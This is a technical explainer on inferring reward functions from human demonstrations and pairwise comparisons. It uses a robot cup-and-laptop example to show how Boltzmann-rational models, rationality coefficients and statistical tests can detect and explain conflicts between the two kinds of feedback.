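# What it means when a person's demonstrations and comparisons point to different rewards

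## How a learner infers a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system gets its goal from a person's behaviour and judgments instead of from a formula that a programmer writes. The learner, which may be a robot or software, searches for a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. Researchers turned to this approach because a reward written by hand tends to leave something out, and a machine that pursues an incomplete reward can score well while behaving badly.

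Learners infer rewards mainly from two kinds of evidence, demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, the person shows how to do the task by doing it. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a comparison, the person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes demonstrations as informative but imprecise, and comparisons as isolating one specific point but carrying at most one bit of information each. The paper's learner uses both and assumes that they reflect a single reward. Sometimes no reward that the learner can consider fits both kinds of feedback, and they then conflict. Whether they conflict depends on how the learner turns a demonstration or a comparison answer into evidence about the reward.

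### Features, weights and the human model

Much of this work uses rewards that are linear in features. A feature is a measured property of behaviour, such as distance from a laptop. Let ξ stand for a trajectory, meaning one complete run of behaviour from start to finish, and let Φ(ξ) be the list of its feature values, added up over the run. With a list of weights w, one for each feature, the reward is

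R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ),

so each feature value counts in proportion to its weight. The designer usually supplies the features, which leaves the learner only the weights to find.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) work with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a kitchen table with a laptop on it. Their learner has three features: the sum of squared velocities along the path (a measure of inefficiency), the distance between the cup and the table, and a penalty that starts at a fixed radius from the laptop and grows as the cup gets closer. They write these as costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each setting of the weights on the three features is one candidate reward, and the set of all candidates is the hypothesis space. If a person wants the cup to stay away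 from her own body, no reward in this space represents that preference.

To predict what a person will do from the weights, the learner needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a reward produces feedback (also called an "observation model" or "behavioural model"). A demonstrated path is evidence about the reward only because the human model assigns that path different probabilities under different rewards.

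### Reward-rational choice

The most general human model in common use comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). In this model, every piece of feedback is a choice the person makes, often without noticing, from a set of options.

Besides the reward, the model has a choice set C and a grounding function ψ. The choice set contains the options open to the person. For a comparison, these are the two trajectories shown to her. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories she could have shown, though nobody lists them for her. The grounding function maps each option to a trajectory (or to a probability distribution over trajectories), because the reward scores only trajectories. In demonstrations and comparisons the options are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. It is needed for other kinds of choice, such as whether to switch the robot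 off. Pressing the off button maps to a trajectory in which the robot moves until that moment and then stays still, and leaving the button alone maps to the trajectory that the robot was about to complete.

Given both, the probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c | R) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. A person who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational, and β is her rationality coefficient. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows, the probability gathers on the options with the highest reward.

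Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount ε. Many probability distributions have that average, and the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, so it builds in no further assumption about her. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. The derivation justifies the formula as a default for someone who knows only how good the choices are on average, but it gives no reason to expect that real mistakes follow this distribution.

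Learning from demonstrations also requires an assumption about the choice set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A learner that includes both packets in her choice set will wrongly conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

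The learner then infers the reward using Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability of the observed feedback under that reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

### The likelihood of a demonstration and of a comparison

For a comparison between trajectories A and B, the general rule shrinks to two terms:

P(A over B | R) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))).

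Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. β determines how reliably the person's answer matches the reward. When β is high, she nearly always picks the better trajectory, unless the two have almost equal rewards.

For a demonstration ξ_D the numerator looks the same, but the denominator runs over the whole set Ξ of trajectories that the person could have shown:

P(ξ_D | R) = exp(β R(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ)), summed over all ξ in Ξ.

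In this formula, β measures how close the person's performance is to optimal, so it reflects clumsiness with the controls as well as uncertainty about what she wants.

Some learners instead model a demonstration as a series of choices among actions. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give the reason that nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance if chance affects what happens after each action. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q is the reward of the action plus the value of what follows, and the probability of the demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Ghosal and colleagues compute Q assuming that the later steps are noisy too, whereas Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, compute it as if every later step were optimal. Two learners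 with the same β can therefore predict different behaviour, so reusing a value of β from another paper requires checking which likelihood it belongs to.

The two kinds of feedback also constrain the reward differently. This is easiest to see as β goes to infinity, when each choice becomes a hard constraint on the weights, w · (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0. A comparison gives one such inequality, which cuts the space of weights in half, while a demonstration gives one for every alternative in the choice set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a rug and a goal. A comparison between two routes that both reach the goal can rule out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration also rules out rewards that make the goal bad, because some of the alternatives never reach it.

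Whether demonstrations or comparisons narrow down the reward more depends on how much feedback the learner gets. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a learner five pieces of feedback of a single kind in a small gridworld, and demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including poor ones that no competent person would demonstrate, and Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited feedback they leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations.

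Jeon and colleagues combine demonstrations and comparisons by multiplying their likelihoods. This assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent of each other given the reward. Their formula has a single reward but lets each piece of feedback have its own β. A current learner by Baur and colleagues takes the same approach, with one shared reward and a separate likelihood for each type of feedback.

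There are good reasons to let β differ between types of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues point out that steering a robot through a task may be much harder than saying which of two recordings looks better, so the same person can be erratic when demonstrating and dependable when comparing. They found that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed one value for every type of feedback. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations still require the designer to specify β. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) varies β even within one type of feedback. Its learner assumes a single reward but uses separate rationality parameters for the demonstrations people made before and after they were told to attend to neglected features.

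### A cup, a laptop and two routes

A stripped-down version of the cup task is enough to show how these formulas behave. The robot can carry the cup by a short route S, which passes the laptop, or by a long route L, which avoids it. Let d be the reward of L minus the reward of S. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(β R(L)) gives

P(L) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

Suppose L is one unit longer than S, S has a laptop penalty of two units, and the person's weights are 0.6 against length and 0.8 against the laptop penalty. Then d = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so L is the better route. She chooses it with probability 0.88 when β = 2, but only 0.62 when β = 0.5, although her weights are the same. If she cared about length alone, d would be negative and she would be more likely to choose S at any positive β.

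The formula applies directly to a comparison between S and L. Using it for a demonstration too, with a separate β, is a simplification, because a person who guides a robot arm chooses among countless paths rather than two. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) also reduce demonstrations to comparisons in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, where they train their reward model by treating each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with random behaviour.

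The Boltzmann model's predictions depend on how many options the learner counts. At d = 1 and β = 2, adding two near-copies of S with the same reward to the choice set lowers the predicted probability of L from 0.88 to 0.71, even though nothing about the person has changed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this effect in an online study of routes around an obstacle. When people had one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two additional routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, but the observed share was 41%. That group had only 37 people, but the difference from the prediction was statistically significant. The two-route version of the cup task avoids the problem by treating all the variants of S as one option, which for this purpose is probably closer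 to how people see the choice.

### Why β needs a fixed scale

Only the product βd appears in the formula for P(L). If both of the person's weights are doubled, to 1.2 and 1.6, d becomes 2. If β is also halved, from 2 to 1, βd is still 2 and P(L) is still 0.88. With any number of features and options, multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves every predicted probability unchanged. So if the weights may take any size, no amount of feedback can distinguish strong preferences that a person expresses erratically from weak preferences that she expresses with care.

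Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore restrict w to unit norm, meaning that the squares of the weights add up to one (as with 0.6 and 0.8), so that values of β can be compared across candidate rewards. This restriction doesn't change which trajectory is best, because rescaling a reward never does. An upper limit on the norm, such as the one Bıyık and colleagues impose, would not be enough for a learner that also has to find β, because the weights could still shrink while β grew, leaving all predictions unchanged. Reversing the sign of every weight and of β would also leave predictions unchanged, so learners keep β at zero or above.

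If a learner has only one type of feedback and the norm of the weights isn't fixed, it can set β = 1 and let the size of the weights absorb the difference. With both types, rescaling the weights changes the β for demonstrations and the β for comparisons by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Setting β = 1 for both therefore assumes that the person demonstrates exactly as reliably as she compares.

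Fixing the norm of the weights does not remove every trade-off between the weights and β. In the cup task, weights of 0 on length and 1 on the laptop penalty also have unit norm. They give d = 2, so with β = 1 they predict the same probability, 0.88, as weights of 0.6 and 0.8 with β = 2. A learner therefore cannot distinguish these two people from choices between S and L alone. It needs choices between other pairs of routes, with a different balance of length and laptop penalty.

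### Three explanations of a conflict

Suppose the person's demonstrations favour S and her comparisons favour L. The learner is trying to infer a single value of d, but the two kinds of feedback seem to require values with opposite signs.

The first possible explanation is noise. The person wants L and decides as the human model assumes, but she demonstrates less reliably than the learner expects. With d = 1 and β = 0.5, three demonstrations will show S at least twice about 32% of the time, compared with 4% when β = 2. Noise doesn't favour the worse route, so L is still the more probable choice in each demonstration.

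Systematic bias is a departure from the human model that pushes choices in a consistent direction. For example, the person might take the short route out of habit whenever she guides the arm by hand, even though she would call L better if she saw both routes. More demonstrations then strengthen the wrong conclusion. The human model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

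When a feature is missing, the person may decide just as the model assumes but care about something the learner's reward leaves out. Suppose she stands beside the long route while demonstrating and takes S to keep the cup away from her body, but the recordings she compares show an empty room. Her preferences are consistent, but a learner whose reward includes only length and laptop penalty cannot represent them, so its hypothesis space is misspecified. A low β for every candidate reward can be a sign of this, which is why Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues infer β jointly with the reward and call it situational confidence.

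## Establishing that the two kinds of feedback really conflict

A person's demonstrations and comparisons conflict when no single reward is compatible with both. A learner that fits a separate reward to each will almost always get two different rewards, but that difference alone doesn't show a conflict. Many rewards are compatible with each kind of feedback, and the learner's prior helps determine which one it picks.

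If a person were perfectly rational, a conflict would be easy to establish, because each of her choices would be a hard constraint on the reward. One demonstration of the short route S and one comparison in which she preferred the long route L would contradict each other. A Boltzmann-rational person can make either choice at any finite β, so her feedback never rules out a reward completely. In practice, testing for a conflict means checking whether the best shared reward fits the feedback so much worse than two separate rewards that chance is an unlikely explanation.

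### Different estimates without a conflict

Partial identifiability means that several different rewards explain the same feedback equally well, and more feedback of the same kind does not help tell them apart. A small extension of the cup task shows how this can look like a conflict.

This example adds a third feature, the height at which the robot carries the cup, and sets β = 1 so that the size of the weights also reflects the person's reliability. The demonstrations involve only S and L, both at the same height. As before, L is one unit longer and avoids a laptop penalty of two units, so d = 2p − l, where l is the weight against length and p is the weight against the laptop penalty. If a very large number of demonstrations establishes that d = 1, every reward with 2p − l = 1 explains them equally well, whatever the weight h against height. The comparisons are between two recordings of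 route L that differ only by one unit of height. They establish that h = 1 but give no information about l or p.

A learner whose prior favours small weights will choose the smallest ones that fit. From the demonstrations it gets l = −0.2, p = 0.4 and h = 0, which includes a mild liking for long routes. From the comparisons it gets l = 0, p = 0 and h = 1. Every weight differs between the two results, but l = 0.6, p = 0.8 and h = 1 fits both kinds of feedback perfectly.

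*Robots That Know What to Ask* makes the general point that a robot with only demonstrations cannot tell whether apparent indifference to a feature is a real preference, so it would be a mistake to treat h = 0 as a finding. The learner in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) works out which features the demonstrations leave underspecified and then chooses comparisons to settle them.

Some ambiguity remains even when the feedback covers every feature. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave each kind of feedback exactly as it was. An important one is potential shaping, which assigns every state s a number v(s) and adds γv(s′) − v(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. The additions cancel along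 a trajectory, except at its two ends. Without discounting, for example, a reward could add one unit when the cup leaves the shelf and subtract it when the cup reaches the table, and every complete delivery would score the same as before.

Boltzmann-rational demonstrations cannot reveal potential shaping. Comparisons of complete trajectories cannot reveal it either if the potential v is the same for every starting state, but comparisons of fragments can, because fragments may end anywhere. A reward fitted to demonstrations can therefore differ from one fitted to comparisons in almost every state and still describe the same preferences. A sound test for conflict must compare what the two rewards predict, or compare only quantities that both kinds of feedback determine.

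Skalse and colleagues also prove that when each source can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. They add that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities within a single environment. Their results describe the best case, because they assume unlimited data and a correct human model.

Baur and colleagues found that types of feedback complement each other in this way. They gave their learner, MAVRL, simulated feedback about a ten-by-ten gridworld, one type at a time, and mapped the estimated reward and its uncertainty. Two demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left large regions undetermined. The 256 comparisons covered more of the grid, but the learner could assign high rewards to squares that trajectories often cross on the way to somewhere better. When all the types were combined,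 the estimate came close to the true reward.

A single true reward generated all of this feedback, so the differences between the maps could not reflect a conflict in what the simulated person wanted. Estimates from a single type of feedback were still far from the true reward. Baur and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards differ only by potential shaping and rescaling. Across three gridworlds, the distance from the true reward was 0.413 to 0.719 for estimates from one type of feedback and 0.383 to 0.520 for estimates from all four types (demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops).

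Part of the combined learner's advantage came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, the best pair of types still led to better behaviour than any single type in all three gridworlds. Spreading the same budget over all four types led to worse behaviour than the best single type in two of them. So the types complement each other, but adding another type doesn't always make up for the feedback it replaces.

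### The cup example in numbers

The original cup task has only two routes, S and L, so demonstrations and comparisons both give evidence about the same quantity, and partial identifiability can't explain a disagreement about it. Suppose the person demonstrates L in 6 of 20 trials and prefers L in 16 of 20 comparisons.

| Feedback | L chosen | Share | Log-odds of L | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
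| Demonstrations | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.49 |
| Comparisons | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | +1.39 | 0.56 |
| Both together | 22 of 40 | 0.55 | +0.20 | 0.32 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share choosing L to the share choosing S. Under the Boltzmann model they equal βd, so the table gives one estimate of βd from each kind of feedback and one from the pooled choices. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the person made a new set of choices.

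The demonstrations give a negative estimate of βd and the comparisons give a positive one. But people who are indifferent between two routes will also produce estimates with opposite signs quite often, so the signs alone are weak evidence that the two kinds of feedback conflict.

### Comparing separate fits with a shared fit

The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed choices are under two hypotheses. Engle's (1984) survey of econometric tests describes it as comparing the hypotheses directly and on an equal basis. Applying it to the cup task takes four steps.

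1. Fit each type alone. For the demonstrations, the best value of βd gives L a probability of 0.30, and the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices) is −12.22. For the comparisons the best probability is 0.80 and the log-likelihood is −10.01. The total is −22.23.
2. Fit both types together with one value of βd. The best shared probability is 0.55, and the log-likelihood is −27.53.
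3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. This gives 10.6.
4. Compare the result with a chi-square distribution. The separate fits use two parameters and the shared fit uses one, so the distribution has one degree of freedom. If one value of βd lay behind all 40 choices, a statistic this large would occur about once in a thousand repetitions (p ≈ 0.001).

Separate fits can never do worse than a shared one, because both can use the shared fit's value. The chi-square distribution accounts for this by describing how much the fit tends to improve when the extra parameter is unnecessary.

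This result rejects the hypothesis that the same d and β produced both sets of choices, with every choice independent of the others. That rules out sampling error under one shared β, but it doesn't show whether the person demonstrates out of habit, whether the reward lacks a feature, or whether giving each type of feedback its own β would repair the fit.

When the reward has several weights, the number of degrees of freedom is the number of quantities that both kinds of feedback determine. In the three-weight example above there are none, so the shared fit matches the data as well as the separate fits do, and the statistic is zero however different the estimates look. Subtracting the shared fit's three weights from the separate fits' six would wrongly give three degrees of freedom.

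The independence assumption is easy to violate. A person who guides the arm along S once may repeat the movement for the rest of the session without reconsidering it. If every four demonstrations, and every four comparisons, amounted to one decision, the effective statistic would fall to about 10.6 / 4 = 2.65, and p would rise to 0.10. To guard against this, the learner can collect feedback over several sessions and treat each session as a single observation.

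Comparisons may also disagree with each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined datasets of human judgments that developers use to train language models. It counted an inconsistency whenever the same annotator's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points, and found that these were routine for the typical annotator, not just for a few unreliable ones. A learner should therefore repeat some comparisons and some demonstrations before comparing the two types of feedback. If repeated comparisons differ from each other as much as they differ from the demonstrations, the type of feedback may have little to do with the disagreement.

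### Comparing the two estimates

Another way to test for a conflict is to divide the difference between the two estimates by its standard error. In the cup task the difference is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.23. The demonstrations and comparisons are separate choices, so the variances of the two estimates add, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.49² + 0.56², which is 0.74. The difference is 3.0 standard errors (p ≈ 0.003).

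*Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1978) gives a general way to test an assumption by comparing two estimates. One relies on the assumption and is as precise as possible if it holds. The other is less precise but approaches the right value with more data, whether or not the assumption holds. If the two estimates differ by more than their imprecision can explain, the assumption is probably false.

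The assumption in doubt for a reward learner is that both kinds of feedback share one βd. The pooled estimate of 0.20 relies on this assumption, while the comparisons-only estimate of 1.39 does not. Both estimates use the comparisons, so the variance of their difference is no longer just the sum of their variances. The general formula, given by the econometrics software publisher Estima, also subtracts twice their covariance. Hausman's result makes it unnecessary to compute that covariance. If the assumption holds, the variance of the difference is the variance of the less precise estimate minus the variance of the more precise one.

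In the cup task this variance is 0.3125 − 0.1010 = 0.2115. The squared difference divided by it is 6.6, which gives p ≈ 0.01 on one degree of freedom. The direct comparison of demonstrations with comparisons gives 3.0², or about 9.1, and the likelihood-ratio statistic was 10.6. With enough data these figures would agree, but with 20 choices of each kind they depend on how the learner estimates the variances. For instance, calculating both standard errors from the pooled share of 0.55 raises the direct comparison from 9.1 to 12.3. *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests* (Woutersen and Hausman, 2018) shows that making better use of both hypotheses when estimating the variances makes Hausman's test more likely to detect a real violation. All the versions reject a shared βd in this example, but in a borderline case the result could depend on which version the learner uses.

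Hausman's test also requires an estimate that the researcher can trust whatever the test finds. In econometrics, theory sometimes supplies one. Here, trusting the comparisons would mean assuming that people compare without bias, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out. *Hausman Tests*, an encyclopedia article, describes an extension by the econometrician Halbert White in which neither estimate has to be right when the model is wrong. A large difference then shows that the two kinds of feedback lead to different answers, but not which answer is wrong.

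The two estimates can also agree when both are wrong. If the person takes S out of habit and the recordings happen to make the laptop look farther away than it is, both estimates may favour S, and every test in this section would pass.

For a reward with several weights, the squared ratio becomes δᵀV⁻¹δ, where δ is the list of differences between the two estimates and V is the covariance matrix of those differences. The weights must be on the same scale in both fits, and neither fit may contain shaping that the other lacks. The prior can also create an apparent conflict. Suppose the learner's prior for the height weight is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the demonstrations contain no information about height. The demonstration-based estimate is then 0 with an apparent standard error of 0.3, both of which come entirely from the prior. If the comparisons give 1 with a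 standard error of 0.1, the two estimates differ by more than three standard errors.

### Predicting one kind of feedback from the other

The learner can also fit the reward to one kind of feedback and check how well it predicts the other. It first fits the comparisons, which gives a posterior distribution (the probabilities it assigns to values of P(L) after seeing the data). It then draws a value of P(L) from that distribution, simulates 20 demonstrations with it, and repeats this many times. With a uniform prior on P(L), 6 or fewer of the 20 demonstrations take L in about 0.13% of repetitions. A learner fitted to the demonstrations instead assigns a probability of about 0.12% to L winning 16 or more of 20 comparisons.

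The learner needs to draw the share from the posterior because 20 comparisons are too few to estimate it precisely. If it treats the observed share of 0.80 as exact, it will calculate the probability of 6 or fewer demonstrations of L as about two in a million, which is hundreds of times too small.

Using the same feedback for fitting and checking causes the opposite error. In an ordinary posterior predictive check, the learner fits the model to all the data and then tests whether the fitted model can reproduce them. A model fitted to all 40 choices assigns a probability of 4.9% to 6 or fewer demonstrations of L, which looks marginal. The demonstrations have pulled the estimate towards themselves, so they seem less surprising than they should.

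*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) discusses this weakness and develops a check that avoids it. Evidence synthesis combines several imperfect data sources to estimate something that nobody can measure directly, such as how common an infection is. A reward learner with two kinds of feedback faces a similar problem. Presanis and colleagues split the shared parameter into two copies, give each copy its own share of the evidence, and fit the two parts independently. They then examine the posterior distribution of the difference between the copies. If that distribution is symmetric with a single peak, their "conflict p-value" is twice the probability on whichever side of zero has less, so a small value means strong conflict.

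In the cup task, with a uniform prior on P(L) for each copy, the conflict p-value is about 0.0016. Presanis and colleagues generally recommend Jeffreys priors, which are designed to have little influence on the result, and advise repeating the calculation with other priors. This guards against the false conflict over height described above.

In one application, Presanis and colleagues combine twelve sources on HIV among women attending prenatal clinics. Two sources conflicted with the rest. One put the share of women who inject drugs at 12 of 882, and the other put HIV prevalence among such women at 10 of 473. The check located the disagreement but did not explain it, and they describe it as showing where further analysis is needed.

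Their study of the 2009 influenza pandemic shows how uncertainty can hide a disagreement. They compared two estimates of the number of people with symptoms, one based on antibody surveys and the other on medical consultations and severe cases. In the children's age groups, the conflict p-values were below 0.1. In the adult groups, the antibody samples were so small that the estimates were compatible with almost anything, and the check found no conflict. Similarly, the predictions of a reward learner with three demonstrations will be too vague for any set of comparisons to contradict them.

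The influenza model also fitted the data reasonably well overall, but it accommodated the disagreement by making the proportion of infections that cause symptoms implausibly low. A flexible reward can do the same with a weight that the feedback barely constrains, so the weights of the shared fit are worth inspecting as well as its likelihood.

Predictive checks have a practical advantage for neural network rewards, because the learner doesn't have to match the parameters of two networks. But they need a human model for the behaviour they predict. To predict demonstrations from a reward fitted to comparisons, the learner must assume a value of β for demonstrations, and the calculations above used the value implied by the comparisons. A failed prediction may therefore be due to a wrong β as easily as a wrong reward.

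### Small samples, many weights and many tests

The chi-square distribution and the standard errors are approximations for large samples. Suppose the person had demonstrated L in 3 of 10 trials and preferred it in 8 of 10 comparisons, which are the same shares with half the data. The likelihood-ratio statistic would be 5.3, with p ≈ 0.02. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible tables of results instead of relying on an approximation, gives p ≈ 0.07. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, only the likelihood-ratio test indicates a conflict. Fisher's test tends to be cautious, so its result isn't necessarily better, but a conclusion that depends on the choice of test is weak. With 20 choices of each kind, Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.004, so both tests indicate a conflict.

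If the person never demonstrates L, the log-odds are minus infinity, so the comparison of standard errors no longer works. The likelihood-ratio statistic is still defined, but its p-value is less reliable.

Testing many weights together makes a real conflict harder to detect. A statistic of 10.6 has a p-value of 0.001 on one degree of freedom but 0.39 on ten. If a learner tests ten weights and only the laptop weight differs between the two kinds of feedback, random variation in the other nine can hide the difference. A neural network has so many parameters that the chi-square approximation no longer applies, and separate networks will almost always fit their training data better than a shared one, whether or not the feedback conflicts. With neural networks, the learner should hold back part of each kind of feedback and check whether separate rewards predict the held-out part better than a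 shared reward does.

Testing the weights one at a time avoids the dilution but creates false alarms. When no conflict exists, twenty independent tests at the 0.05 level will still find at least one 64% of the time. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2017), in *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework*, adjust for this by treating all the differences as one set of correlated tests, so the threshold depends on the number of tests and how correlated they are. The adjustment assumes that the posterior distributions are close to normal, which they may not be with only a few dozen demonstrations and comparisons. A researcher who suspects the laptop weight can commit to testing only that weight before collecting the feedback, and then no adjustment is needed.

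## Testing whether different noise levels explain the conflict

The tests in the cup task rejected the hypothesis that a single value of βd explains both kinds of feedback. The mildest explanation is that the person wants the same thing throughout but finds guiding the arm harder than judging recordings. To test this, the learner keeps a single d and fits separate rationality coefficients, β_D for demonstrations and β_C for comparisons.

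### Noise can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it

If d is positive, the Boltzmann model gives L a probability above one half for every positive β and exactly one half at β = 0. So a person who prefers L will demonstrate L at least half the time on average, however clumsy she is. This holds even if her reliability drifts during the session, because an average of probabilities that are all at least one half is also at least one half.

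In the example she demonstrated L in 6 of 20 trials and preferred it in 16 of 20 comparisons. With d positive, the learner can match the comparisons perfectly, but it cannot bring the probability of demonstrating L below 0.5. The best it can do is set β_D to 0. (With d negative it has to set β_C to 0 instead, and the log-likelihood is worse, at −26.08.)

| Model | P(L) in demonstrations | P(L) in comparisons | Log-likelihood | Statistic against separate fits |
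|---|---|---|---|---|
| One d, one β | 0.55 | 0.55 | −27.53 | 10.6 |
| One d, two values of β | 0.50 | 0.80 | −23.87 | 3.29 |
| Separate fits | 0.30 | 0.80 | −22.23 | 0 |

The second β closes about 70% of the gap between the shared fit and the separate fits, but the learner now treats all 20 demonstrations as random choices that carry no information about what she wants.

The usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply to the remaining 3.29, because the best fit lies at the edge of the allowed range. Gail and Simon published a suitable test in 1985 for clinical trials in which a treatment might help some groups of patients and harm others. With two groups, the p-value is half the usual chi-square probability on one degree of freedom. It is halved because coin-flip demonstrations favour L about half the time, and when they do, the model with two values of β fits perfectly. Here, p ≈ 0.035.

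That figure is an approximation for large samples. The exact probability of 6 or fewer heads in 20 fair coin flips is 0.058. So noise is a weak explanation, but 20 demonstrations don't exclude it. It becomes much less plausible if her demonstrations are even slightly reliable. If she demonstrated L 60% of the time, only 0.65% of sessions would have 6 or fewer demonstrations of L.

As with the shared-β test, repeated choices would weaken the evidence. If every four choices counted as only one decision, the statistic would fall to about 0.8 and p would rise to 0.18. Doubling the amount of independent feedback, with the same shares, would lower p to about 0.005.

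The argument also depends on there being only two options. Changing β cannot reverse which of two trajectories is more likely, but it can change how often the person ends up in a group of trajectories. Suppose the learner counts three equally good versions of S and one of L, with d = 1. At β = 0.25, the Boltzmann model then predicts L in 30% of demonstrations, which matches the data without any bias. People don't seem to spread their deliberate choices over similar routes in this way, as the online route study by Bobu, Scobee and colleagues found. But slips of the hand may well produce one route more often than the other. If a long route has more places where the arm can drift off course, clumsiness alone could turn many attempts at L into S. Before rejecting noise as the explanation, the learner should therefore check what errors the person makes when it knows what she is trying to do.

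### Testing scale and tastes with several weights

Transport economists faced a similar problem when they combined records of people's actual trips with survey answers about hypothetical ones. Their standard choice model has the same form as the Boltzmann model, and its scale parameter plays the role of β. In 1993 Swait and Louviere published a test of whether two such data sets differ only in scale or also in tastes, meaning the relative sizes of the weights. For a model with K weights, the test works as follows.

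1. Fit each data set alone. The scale cannot be separated from the weights at this stage, so each fit gives K numbers.
2. Fit both data sets with one set of weights and one extra number, the scale of the second relative to the first. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, a study of how people choose between modes of transport, describes the usual method, which is to set one data set's scale to one and estimate the others.
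3. Compute the likelihood-ratio statistic. The separate fits use 2K parameters and the joint fit uses K + 1, so the chi-square distribution has K − 1 degrees of freedom. A large statistic means that no rescaling makes the two sets of weights agree.
4. If the data pass that test, fit them again with equal scales. Comparing this fit with the one in step 2, on one degree of freedom, shows whether the scales differ.

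Suppose the robot offers routes with several different balances of length and laptop penalty. The demonstrations give weights of 0.3 against length and 0.4 against the laptop penalty, and the comparisons give 1.2 and 1.6. The second pair is four times the first, so a single reward with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 explains both, with β_D = 0.5 and β_C = 2. If the demonstrations had given 0.4 and 0.1 instead, neither pair would be a positive multiple of the other, and with enough data step 3 would reject the joint fit.

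Researchers in health economics use the same test to compare groups of people. *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea* applied it to diagnosed patients and to undiagnosed people at high risk. The statistics exceeded the critical value of 40.11 on 27 degrees of freedom, so the study treated the groups as having different preferences and did not pool them. A rejection is more ambiguous in reward learning because both kinds of feedback come from one person, and a habit or a missing feature could distort the relative weights just as different tastes would.

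When S and L are the only options, K is 1 and step 3 has no degrees of freedom, because an extra number that could take either sign would match any pair of estimates. We can still test only whether that number is negative, using the Gail-Simon test.

### Measuring β with a calibration reward

The fit with two values of β was free to choose whatever β_D suited the conflict. An independent measurement takes that freedom away. Ghosal and colleagues obtain one by giving the person a known reward r′, asking her to pursue it, and finding the β that makes her choices most probable:

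β̂ = argmax Σ [β r′(c) − log Σ exp(β r′(c′))].

The outer sum runs over her choices c, and the inner sum runs over the options c′ available each time. At the best value of β, the average reward the model predicts for her choices equals the average she achieved. The predicted average rises with β, so the learner can find the best value by searching over a single number. It repeats this search for each type of feedback.

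Suppose calibration gave β_D = 0.5 and β_C = 1.39 in the cup task. Since β_C d is 1.39 from the comparisons, d must be about 1. The person should then choose L in 62% of demonstrations, and the chance of seeing L in 6 or fewer of 20 would be about 0.35%. The noise explanation would clearly fail, whereas it was borderline in the test without calibration.

This calculation treats the calibrated values as exact. If calibration consisted of 20 choices between two routes whose rewards differ by one unit, the standard error of β_D would be about 0.46, so an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with choosing at random. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 would take about 200 choices. Longer demonstrations are more informative because each movement counts as a choice.

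Calibration also assumes that a person can adopt somebody else's reward and will pursue it as reliably as her own. Ghosal and colleagues present calibration as a simple way to study the importance of β and acknowledge that it may be difficult in some settings. A person who reads the value of each outcome off a screen has no doubt about what counts as good. If her own preferences are vaguer, calibration will overestimate how reliably she expresses them.

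### Averaging over unknown rewards

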